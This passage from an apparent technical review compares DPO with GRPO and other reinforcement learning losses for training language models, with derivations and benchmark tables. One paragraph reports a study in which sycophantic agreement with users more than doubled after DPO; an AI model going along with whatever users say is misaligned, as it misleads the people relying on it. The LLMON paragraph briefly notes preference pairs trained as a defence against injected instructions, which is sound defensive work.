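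Even where DPO worked, it mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 with one answer per problem rose from 64.2 to 74.2 per cent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts stayed at about 88 per cent. Tu and colleagues concede that in large, long training runs DPO "lacks exploration and sustained improvement potential", and they suggest efficient reinforcement learning as one way forward.

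### Learning from outputs the generator did not write

The limit on exploration matters less if the outputs come from a source other than the generator. DPO can train on outputs from any source, whereas GRPO's update assumes that a recent version of the generator wrote them and needs a correction when one didn't.

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models to answer questions by translating them into formal constraints and running Z3, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. The preference pairs were drawn from about 14,300 worked attempts by another model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash. An attempt counted as gold if it reached the right answer and the constraints it tested were relevant and non-trivial, as silver if the answer was right but the formal support was weak, and as rejected if it failed in some other way.

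The researchers first trained the models to imitate gold attempts, then used DPO to train them to prefer gold attempts to silver or rejected ones. A silver attempt would have passed a simple answer check, so the models learn a distinction between gold and silver that they could not learn from a verdict on the answer alone. The test set contained 7,254 problems, with four attempts at each.

| Model size | Stage | Accuracy per attempt | Problems solved in all four attempts |
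|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Before training | 85.6% | 64.1% |
| | Imitation | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| | Imitation, then DPO | 97.0% | 91.7% |
| 9 billion | Before training | 94.8% | 85.8% |
| | Imitation | 97.2% | 92.3% |
| | Imitation, then DPO | 97.7% | 93.4% |
| 27 billion | Before training | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| | Imitation | 98.9% | 97.1% |
| | Imitation, then DPO | 99.5% | 98.6% |

Imitation produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models, and part of what DPO added may reflect more training. To test this, Ganguly and colleagues gave another copy of the smallest model further imitation training, using the same amount of computation as DPO. On five harder benchmarks, both versions solved about 44 per cent of problems in all four attempts. The DPO version had higher accuracy per attempt (60.3 against 59.1 per cent) and solved more problems at least once (71.8 against 70.0 per cent).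 These gains are small, and the paper does not include a reinforcement learning run for comparison.

Imitation made the largest model slightly worse, but DPO then lifted it above its starting point. On at least one benchmark, a set of law-school logic puzzles, this model was already more consistent than DeepSeek-v4 Flash before training, so it had little to gain by copying DeepSeek-v4 Flash. It could still learn from the contrast between DeepSeek-v4 Flash's good and bad attempts.

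Ettinger and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. For each prompt, they took the preferred output from Qwen3-32B and the dispreferred one from Qwen3-0.6B, a far weaker model, without checking either answer. Training a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model to imitate the preferred outputs lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9. They suggest that the preferred outputs were weaker than the data the model had already imitated, so copying them no longer helped.

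Besides making the model more reliable, DPO on these pairs increased the share of AIME mathematics competition problems that it solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. Tu and colleagues saw no such increase in eight attempts on MATH-500, but there was less room for improvement on that benchmark, and their model wrote both outputs in each pair itself. The source of the outputs may therefore matter more than the loss for whether preference training helps a model solve problems it previously could not.

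A generator can also write the preferred output itself with help from a critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) applies this to creative writing and research reports, which no validator can mark as right or wrong. The generator writes a draft, a critic comments on it, and the generator revises. If a judge model prefers the revision, the revision becomes the preferred output and the draft becomes the dispreferred one. DPO then trains the generator on the original request without the critique, so that its first drafts come to resemble its revisions.

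The critic learns by GRPO instead. It writes four critiques of the same draft, and the generator revises the draft once under each. The judge then scores each critique from 1 to 10, based on whether it identifies a real weakness, whether the generator acts on it and whether that aspect improves. GRPO suits the critic because the four critiques are fresh samples for one prompt, with graded scores. It suits the generator less well because each revision responds to a longer prompt that includes the critique, so it is not an ordinary sample for the original request.

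With an eight-billion-parameter model in each role, three alternating rounds of 2,000 pairs raised the generator's score on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, from 72.3 to 76.7. A version that trained the critic once and then the generator once, on 6,000 pairs, reached 76.0. After DPO, the generator's unaided first drafts therefore scored higher than the revisions it had made with that critic's help before its own training, which scored 75.1. Human readers preferred the alternating version on 36 of 50 prompts and the single-round version on five. But Kim and colleagues used DPO for the generator in every condition, so their results also leave open whether reinforcement learning would have done better.

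### A preference stage next to reinforcement learning

Developers of open models often use both methods. Ettinger and colleagues train Olmo 3 first by imitation, then with DPO, and finally by reinforcement learning on verdicts from answer checkers, program tests and model judges. They tested this order on the seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Training after imitation | Average of ten benchmarks |
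|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| DPO | 72.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

The preference stage raised the final model's average score by 2.2 points. Reinforcement learning added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 directly after imitation, so the averages do not support Ettinger and colleagues' claim that it brings greater improvements after DPO. The model with both stages finished higher because it already scored higher before reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from a single run, and about a third of the 2.2 points comes from GPQA, a science test that the researchers list among their noisiest.

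The two stages improved different skills. DPO raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8 to 75.1, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 70.7. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, DPO lowered the score from 77.9 to 75.9, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 82.8. With both stages, the model scored 73.4 on LiveCodeBench and 82.3 on IFEval, so it kept most of each gain.

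Pairs from two different models can also pass on unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with whatever a user says, in a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage, and the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. About half of the DPO pairs combined a stronger model's output with a weaker one's, and most of the rest were judged by a GPT model. Training on the first kind alone produced more sycophancy than training on the second. The model learns every consistent difference between the preferred and rejected outputs, including differences in manner nobody meant to reward. Pass/fail pairs from a single generator should carry less of this risk, but the length problem described earlier shows they still carry some.

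*Thomson* (2026), a recipe for adapting large models, argues for a preference stage mainly on cost. It describes reinforcement learning on fresh samples as the most direct way to shape behaviour, but expensive. Some habits, such as how the model identifies itself and formats its output, are cheaper to specify through existing preference data than to discover by trial and error. The recipe therefore runs two stages of DPO before reinforcement learning, one on broad preferences and one on research tasks with many steps.

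*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) reverses the order. It trains two IBM Granite models with five stages of GRPO on about 169,000 prompts, then finishes with DPO on only about 1,000 pairs. The pairs teach the models to respect the boundaries between different parts of their input, as a defence against text that poses as an instruction. DPO comes last so that the general training cannot erode this behaviour. The small set of pairs is a quick way to make a correction that might not justify another stage of reinforcement learning.

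Not every recent recipe includes a preference stage for this sort of work. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses GRPO even for open-ended requests, with scores from a reward model, so that the reward applies to the model's current outputs instead of a fixed dataset. This is a reason to avoid old data more than a reason to avoid preference pairs. RLAC and DPO-VP both draw new samples in every round, which avoids much of the problem while still using DPO.

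## The case for reinforcement learning on the verdict itself

A verdict of 1 or 0 is already a reward, and its average over the generator's outputs is the pass rate. Reinforcement learning on verdicts therefore directly optimises the pass rate, which is what developers want to raise. DPO trains the generator to order pairs correctly, which raises the pass rate only to the extent that better ordering leads to more passing outputs.

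### How a lower DPO loss can mean a lower reward

In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, DPO failed because C never appeared in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO can lower the average reward even with unlimited clean pairs. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible outputs, so training can't set each output's probability independently, and DPO can only fit the best compromise across the training pairs.

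Their example has three outputs and a single parameter, θ. The probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to *e*<sup>θ</sup>, *e*<sup>−θ</sup> and 1, so raising the probability of A always lowers that of B. The rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and training starts at θ = 0, where each output has a probability of one third. If nearly all the pairs compare A with C, the DPO loss is lowest near θ = 1/β. With β = 2, the probabilities become 0.507, 0.186 and 0.307. Minimising the loss therefore lowers the average reward from 2 to 1.88, because it makes B, the best output, less likely.

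The optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning can't have a lower average reward than the reference model it starts from. The reference model's KL penalty is zero, so its score on the objective equals its average reward. Since the penalty is never negative, any generator that scores at least as well must have at least as high an average reward.

The example depends on lopsided data. If all three pairings were equally common, DPO would raise the probability of B, as it should. A generator that samples its own pairs is unlikely to compare A with C almost exclusively, so the proof shows that the loss allows this failure but is little guide to how often it happens.

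### The policy gradient

For one prompt, the pass rate *J* is the sum over all outputs of each output's probability times its verdict. Its gradient is

$$\nabla J \;=\; \sum_{y} r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π to turn a sum over every possible output into an average, which the software can estimate from a few samples. The verdict enters only as a number, so the validator can be any program. The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It samples outputs, multiplies the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward, and updates the generator with the average.

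With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE raises the probability of passing outputs and makes no update for failing ones. Most versions first subtract a baseline from every reward. Since probabilities sum to one, ∇log π averages to zero over the generator's own outputs, so a baseline shared by all outputs to a prompt leaves the average update unchanged. A well-chosen baseline makes individual updates much less noisy. If nine outputs in ten pass, for example, a baseline of 0.9 reduces the weight on each passing output's gradient from 1 to 0.1 and gives each failing output a weight of −0.9.

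### PPO's clipping and value network

The formula assumes that the current generator wrote the samples. But sampling is slow, so developers often make several updates on each batch, and after the first update the samples are slightly out of date. PPO corrects for this with a ratio ρ<sub>*t*</sub>, which is the probability of token *t* under the current generator divided by its probability when the software sampled it. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, give the objective, which training maximises, as

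$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

*A<sub>t</sub>* is the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the result was than expected. The clip function limits the ratio to a narrow range. For example, if ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.30 when sampled, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.36, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability falls below 0.24. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the generator, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model.

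Clipping the ratio seems to matter. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) added the ratio without clipping to a method that imitates passing outputs, and the method did worse than with no correction. They suspect that a few extreme ratios caused this.

PPO uses a value network to estimate an advantage for each token, although the verdict arrives only at the end. If the network's prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.2 at the token where a solution omits a minus sign, the simplest estimate of that token's advantage is −0.4. This can in principle locate the error, which neither a verdict nor a preference pair can do, but the network's predictions may be wrong.

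### GRPO's group baseline

GRPO replaces the value network with the other outputs in the group. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* estimates that this roughly halves memory and computation. For a group with verdicts *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>K</sub>*, the advantage of output *i* is

$$A_i \;=\; \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

In the earlier example with eight outputs and three passes, the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.48. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.48, or about +1.29, and each fail has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.48, or about −0.77. The advantages sum to about +3.87 for the three passes and −3.87 for the five fails, so the two groups have equal total weight. Every token in an output receives that output's advantage, so even the correct steps in a failed solution receive −0.77.

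| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, but some developers remove these too. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) makes only one update per batch, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect. It also drops the KL penalty, and notes that this leaves REINFORCE with group-normalised rewards.

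If all verdicts in a group agree, every advantage is zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a GRPO variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one pass and one fail. Xiong and colleagues found that discarding unanimous groups accounts for most of GRPO's lead over plain REINFORCE. Their REINFORCE used rewards of +1 and −1 without a baseline, so when every output for a prompt failed, training made all of them less likely without indicating what should replace them. When the researchers filtered out unanimous groups, REINFORCE matched GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference.

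### Accuracy compared with DPO

Xiong and colleagues trained two models on competition and school mathematics and tuned each method separately. The figures are averages over three tests, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Repeated DPO with new samples | 48.8 | not tested |
| Imitation of passes | 52.3 | 25.9 |
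| Imitation of passes, with ratio and clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| REINFORCE without unanimous groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO's average lead of 7.5 points over DPO is one of the clearest results in favour of reinforcement learning, since DPO also trained on new samples from the model. But the lead was uneven, at 14.3 points on Minerva Math and 5.3 and 2.9 on the other two tests, and the DPO run used a different codebase. GRPO also beat the best imitation method by only 0.2 points, so these results are at least as much evidence against DPO as for GRPO.

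The same ordering appears with agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. *ARPO* (2025) compares methods on the same tasks with equal numbers of attempts. GRPO scored 26.0 per cent, KTO (a loss for unpaired verdicts) 24.6, DPO 22.4 and imitation of successful attempts 21.8. But GRPO was trained online and the other three offline, so fresh samples may explain part of its lead.

### Learning from stored verdicts

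Reinforcement learning can also use outputs and verdicts that a team collected earlier, without sampling during training. Avoiding this sampling was one of DPO's main practical advantages. Several losses work on previously collected data without forming pairs.

**Imitation of passes** is the simplest method. The software discards every failing output and raises the log-probability of the rest. Unlike with DPO and GRPO, the generator learns from prompts on which every output passed, but it learns nothing from prompts on which every output failed. Unless the software limits the number of outputs per prompt, a prompt with seven passes counts seven times as much as a prompt with one, so easy prompts dominate the training.

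**Reward-weighted imitation** keeps the failing outputs but gives them less weight. The weights are exp(*r*/β), from the formula for π\*, so imitating the reference model's outputs with these weights moves the generator towards π\*. At β = 0.1, a pass has so much more weight than a fail that the method in effect imitates only the passes. When all of a prompt's outputs get the same verdict, their weights are equal and the generator imitates the reference model.

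**Unpaired losses** compare each output with a threshold instead of with another output. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes its form from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With ℓ for an output's log-ratio and *z* for the reference point, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} \;=\; \begin{cases} \lambda_{1}\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta \ell - z)\big] & \text{for a pass} \\ \lambda_{0}\,\big[1-\sigma(z - \beta \ell)\big] & \text{for a fail} \end{cases}$$

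The constants λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>0</sub> let a developer compensate for unequal numbers of passes and fails. KTO's update is strongest for outputs at the reference point and weakens on both sides of it. KTO therefore does little to raise the probability of a passing output that has become very unlikely, whereas DPO's update is strongest for the pairs the generator gets most wrong.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the task as classification. Their method, BCO, uses β times the log-ratio, minus a shift δ, to predict whether an output passed:

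$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}} \;=\; \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(\beta \ell - \delta) & \text{for a pass} \\ -\log\sigma(\delta - \beta \ell) & \text{for a fail} \end{cases}$$

"Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment" proves that the loss on a pass plus the loss on a fail is always greater than the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss on that pair, so lowering the sum also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The pass and fail losses are calculated after subtracting a shift, δ, from each score. The bound is tightest when δ is halfway between the average score of the passes and that of the fails, so the paper sets it there.

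This choice gives up a potential advantage over DPO. The two earlier pairs both have a margin of 3, but one has log-ratios of +2 and −1 and the other has −5 and −8. DPO assigns both a loss of 0.55. BCO with δ = 0 and β = 0.1 assigns 1.24 to the first and 1.35 to the second, so it penalises the shared fall in probability. If δ moves to the midpoint of each pair, both losses are 1.24. In training, δ is a moving average over the whole dataset, so it would follow any general decline.

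Jung and colleagues also correct for passes and fails coming from different prompts. This is normal with verdicts, because easy problems supply most of the passes and hard ones most of the fails. They multiply the loss on each fail by an estimate of how much more common its prompt is among the passes than among the fails. With exact pass rates, this weight would be proportional to the odds of passing. A prompt on which everything failed would then have a weight of zero, as it does in GRPO, whereas plain KTO pushes all those outputs down.

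**Regression on the reward** trains each output's log-ratio towards a target. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives the target as (*r* − β log *Z*)/β, where *Z* is the reference model's average of exp(*r*/β) over its outputs. If three outputs in eight pass and β = 0.1, the target is 0.98 for a pass and −9.02 for a fail. Each pass should then become 8/3 times as likely, which would give the passes nearly all the probability. When every output in a group gets the same verdict, the target is zero, which keeps the outputs at their reference probabilities. Because the loss sets a target for each log-ratio and not just the margin between them, it penalises widening the margin by making both outputs less likely.

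| Method | Effect on a failing output | If every output fails | If every output passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of passes | none | no update | raises them all |
| Reward-weighted imitation | imitates it weakly | imitates the reference model | imitates the reference model |
| KTO | lowers it | lowers them all | raises them all |
| BCO with exact pass rates | lowers it by the odds of passing | no update | raises them all |
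| Regression on the reward | lowers it to a target | holds them in place | holds them in place |

Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, compared most of these approaches on stored outputs. They sampled eight solutions per problem in the MATH training set from the model, once, and checked the answers. They also tested an offline policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1, which multiplies each output's gradient by its current probability, averaged per token. This weight shrinks the gradient for failures that are already unlikely. The regression method is an offline version of A\*-PO, which normally draws new samples in its second stage.

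| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Imitation of passes | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| KTO | 46.2 | 46.4 | 29.3 |
| A\*-PO, offline | 44.8 | 46.0 | 29.6 |
| Offline policy gradient | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| Future Policy Approximation | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

The figures are average accuracies over seven mathematics benchmarks. Among the established methods, DPO was best on the first model, the policy gradient was best on the second, and none helped much on the third. On fixed data, using the verdict as a reward is evidently not enough to beat DPO.

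Like DPO, the offline policy gradient lowered the probability of passes when it pushed down failures that overlapped with them. In a long run, accuracy fell sharply after about 14,000 updates. Oh and colleagues' remedy, in the last row, estimates the generator's future state by extending its movement away from the reference model, and uses the probability from that estimate as the weight. The push against a failure therefore weakens before its probability has fallen far. Applying the new weights only to failures gave 47.9 on the first model, so this part of the change accounts for only some of the gain.

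With these weights, training reached 73 per cent on MATH-500 in about three hours on two GPUs, including one hour of sampling. DAPO, which samples throughout training, took around 17 hours to reach a similar level. This weakens the argument that training needs preference pairs to use little compute.

*Bathys* (2026) reports that, for a search agent, KTO gave a stronger and more stable starting point for later reinforcement learning than DPO did from the same pool of attempts. KTO used the attempts individually, while DPO used selected pairs, each with a complete, well-supported attempt and a typical failure. The paper acknowledges that it compares two recipes and does not isolate the effect of the losses.

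### What training on failures adds

In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, imitating passing outputs came within 0.2 points of GRPO, which raises the question of whether failures are worth training on. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separated the two halves of the update by training one copy of a model only on its passing outputs and another only on its failing ones.

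In theory, training on passes only should give the same result as training on failures only. The passes-only loss is minus the total probability of passing outputs, and the failures-only loss is the total probability of failing ones. These probabilities sum to one, so the losses differ by a constant and have the same gradient. Any difference in the results must come from practical approximations, such as making several updates per batch and sampling eight outputs instead of considering all of them.

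Training only on failures and training only on passes can have different effects even after a single sample. Suppose the next token could be a wrong option with probability 0.6, or one of two right options with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If the model samples the wrong option, the failures-only update changes the three scores, in that order, by amounts proportional to −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. Both right options gain in proportion to their existing probabilities. If the model samples the more likely right option, the passes-only update changes the scores by amounts proportional to −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03, so the other right option loses. Over a few samples per prompt, passes-only training can settle on the first correct solutions it samples.

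The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set fit this account. The columns give the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in the stated number of attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Passes only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
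| Failures, with passes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

A model that never trained on a correct solution scored within a point of GRPO on single attempts and beat it when given many attempts. Training only on passes made the model less likely than before to solve a problem within 16 attempts. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly concludes that passes sharpen correct patterns while failures promote exploration, but it finds that training needs both.

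Xiong and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they measured average accuracy per attempt, on which passes-only training does well. They also saw the variety of the model's outputs fall quickly when training left out failures, and GRPO overtook the imitation methods late in training. However, prompts with no passes hurt their REINFORCE runs, which is harder to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' success in training on such prompts. The datasets may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues used the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, most of which a mathematics model can solve at least occasionally. Xiong and colleagues used a collection of about 860,000 problems that extends to international olympiads, and probably had far more prompts on which every output failed.

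Failures become more valuable when a pass is weak evidence, as in RLAC, where an output passes if the critic happens to choose a sound claim. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checks of this kind, such as a few public tests for a program. A failed test proves that the program is wrong, but before training, 20 to 78 per cent of accepted solutions were also wrong, depending on the benchmark and model.

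The NOPO method lowers only the probability of failing outputs. It multiplies the size of each reduction by the group's share of passes, so a group with three passes in eight has a weight of 0.375 and a group with none has a weight of zero. NOPO uses the passes only as a sign of whether the generator has plausible alternatives on that prompt. On average across five benchmarks, the four-billion-parameter model solved 52.9 per cent of problems at least once in 16 attempts after NOPO, compared with 48.9 per cent after GRPO and 46.9 per cent before training. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52.1, 48.3 and 44.9. Zhu and colleagues' weighted version scored between GRPO and NOPO for both models. Scoring the best of 16 attempts favours methods that preserve variety, so NOPO's lead might be smaller on single attempts.

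Groups with no passes can be useful if something other than the verdict distinguishes the outputs. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) has a judge model grade the steps of failed solutions, so that a nearly correct attempt gets a higher reward than one that is far off. In its offline experiments, training on all-failing groups with these grades improved the model's reasoning. This is an advantage of numerical rewards, although preference optimisation could also pair two failures if a judge had graded them.

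### Self-critique systems trained on verdicts

Reinforcement learning can train several roles in the same loop, as long as each role's output receives a reward. Bao and colleagues do this with PPO in SCOP, the scheme described at the start. A correct first solution receives a reward of 1, and a correct final correction receives slightly more. A critique's reward depends on the corrections that follow it, so no single preference pair would capture the whole scheme.

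SCOP averaged 68.8 per cent on four mathematics tests with DeepSeek-Math-7B and 78.4 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B. The strongest competing method without extra filtering, which trained by imitation on three rounds of synthetic critiques, reached 63.4 and 74.8 per cent. When Bao and colleagues replaced PPO with imitation of successful outputs, SCOP's averages fell to 63.5 and 72.5 per cent. This supports reinforcement learning over imitation, but they did not test DPO.

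Most of SCOP's benefit came from better corrections. In a separate analysis of the MATH results with Qwen2.5-7B, SCOP's first answers were right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 for the rival. After correction, SCOP reached 76.6 and the rival 74.6. (The main results give SCOP 78.6 on the same test, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.) SCOP also had help from a larger model with 72 billion parameters, whose critiques it learned to imitate at the start of training.

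*Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* applies GRPO to groups of two actions. Its generator fills in tax forms line by line. The critic either stays silent or objects with a claim, an argument and evidence, and after an objection the generator keeps or revises its value. The correct value is known during training, so the software can score both options, including the one the model did not choose.

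When a group of two has rewards of 1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Objecting is right exactly when the proposed value is wrong, so the critic's two options always have opposite rewards and every line provides a training signal. The generator's options can tie, for instance when the original value and the revision are both wrong, and then the choice provides no training signal. A group of two is close to a preference pair, which is one reason to question how different GRPO and DPO are.

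The gains over ordinary reinforcement learning were small. The four-billion-parameter system filled in 53 per cent of test lines correctly, compared with 52 per cent for a generator trained alone with GRPO and 41 per cent before training. The eight-billion-parameter system reached 57 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the best generator trained alone. Those baselines also had no critic at test time, but the critic in the jointly trained systems repaired very little. In the larger system, 56 of the 57 points came from lines that were right at the first attempt and stayed unchanged. If joint training helped at all, it mainly improved the generator's first proposals.

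Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found a limit of verdict rewards and a way to overcome it. They used mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20 per cent of the time ("Hard") or never in 32 attempts ("Hardest"). A critic accepts or rejects each solution and writes feedback, then the generator tries again, for up to 20 rounds.

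Self-Trained Verification first trained the critic by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the answer check. This helped only marginally, and the gains soon levelled off. A critic can earn this reward by correctly judging that a solution is wrong without finding the flaw, which the generator needs to know. The paper therefore adds a second target. The same model writes better feedback when shown a reference solution, and the critic learns to match that feedback without seeing the reference. On the Hard problems, the final success rate was 20.6 per cent with an untrained critic and 27.4 per cent with the trained critic.

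The researchers then took a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving and continued training it inside the loop, with the critic frozen and the verdict on the final attempt as the reward. Its success rate on first attempts, with no critic present, rose from 10.7 to 14.7 per cent on the Hardest problems and from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent on the Hard ones. The same amount of extra computation on ordinary reinforcement learning brought no improvement.

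Most of that gain came without the trained critic. Across both sets of problems, first-attempt success rose from 23.7 to 29.8 per cent when the generator criticised its own work without special training, and to 31.2 per cent with the trained critic. The trained critic made a larger difference after 20 rounds of feedback, when success reached 43.3 per cent, against 39.4 per cent with self-criticism. The loop itself may have helped by producing occasional passes on problems where the generator's first attempts all failed. Kim and colleagues saw a similar improvement in first drafts when they used DPO to prefer revisions to drafts, so the benefit of training with feedback may not depend on reinforcement learning.

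## Whether DPO and GRPO make the same update

GRPO gives every output its own advantage, while DPO compares outputs two at a time. With pass/fail verdicts, however, GRPO's update is algebraically equivalent to a comparison of passes with fails. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the two methods the same.

### GRPO as a contrast between passes and fails

Let *p* be the share of a prompt's *K* outputs that pass. The mean verdict is then *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so all the passes have one advantage and all the fails have another:

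$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

GRPO multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by its advantage and averages over the group. The passes make up a share *p* of the group, so they contribute *p* × *A*<sub>pass</sub>, or √(*p*(1 − *p*)), times their average gradient. The fails make up a share 1 − *p* and contribute the same multiple of their own average gradient, with a minus sign. The update is therefore

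$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x) \;=\; \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big[\,\bar g_{\text{pass}} - \bar g_{\text{fail}}\,\big]$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average gradients of the passes and of the fails. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that this holds exactly for a group of any size, as long as clipping has not yet taken effect. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had already derived a similar form from the generator's true pass rate, with the clipping and the KL penalty included.

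The weight in front is the standard deviation of the verdicts, which is about 0.48 when three of eight are passes and peaks at 0.5 when half are.

The average over passes minus the average over fails equals the average difference across all pass–fail pairs. Li, Lan and Qi (2026) write GRPO this way in *When Right Meets Wrong*, with the same weight on each pair. Three passes and five fails make 15 pairs, so each gets a weight of 0.48/15, or about 0.032. These are the same 15 pairs that GroupDPO uses, although GRPO's software never forms them.

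### An easy pair and a hard pair

DPO's gradient contains the same difference between a pass and a fail, multiplied by βσ(−β*m*). *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without clipping, the two gradients differ only in their positive weights. DPO's weight depends on how well the generator already separates the pair, and GRPO's depends on how many outputs in the group passed.

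Suppose that a group contains an easy pair, whose margin has grown to 20, and a hard pair, whose margin has fallen to −10. With β = 0.1, the weights are:

| | Easy pair, margin 20 | Hard pair, margin −10 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.012 | 0.073 |
| GRPO, three passes in eight | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| GRPO, one pass in eight | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The learning rate rescales each method's weights, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. DPO gives the hard pair about six times as much weight as the other pair. GRPO weights both pairs equally, however far apart the two responses in each already are, and reduces the weight only when the generator's answers to the prompt are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

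The two updates for a prompt point in exactly the same direction when the reference model is a fresh copy of the generator, because every margin is then zero and every DPO weight is β/2. Averaged over all pairs, the DPO update is the bracketed difference multiplied by 0.05, whereas GRPO multiplies it by 0.48. RLAC returns to this state at the start of every round. Even then, the two methods weight prompts differently. DPO gives the same weight to every prompt with mixed verdicts, while GRPO gives 0.33 to a prompt with one pass in eight and 0.5 to a prompt with four.

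Truong and colleagues' further conclusion that DPO "preserves the same optimization direction as GRPO" doesn't follow when the margins differ. Suppose the easy pair raises some parameter by 1 and the hard pair lowers it by 1. GRPO weights the pairs equally, so these changes cancel, but DPO gives the hard pair more weight, so the parameter falls.

Truong and colleagues' own experiment also gives reason for doubt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to plan the steps of an agent that searches the web and runs code. With plain DPO on freshly sampled attempts, it answered 61.6 per cent of questions correctly on Bamboogle, a search benchmark, and 30.0 per cent on AIME 2024. With Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for agents, it reached 69.6 and 40.0 per cent. Part of the gap may come from how they chose the DPO pairs, though. They kept only the best and worst of four attempts, ranked by a score that also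 penalised length and tool use, so both attempts in some pairs may have been correct.

### Two outputs instead of sixteen

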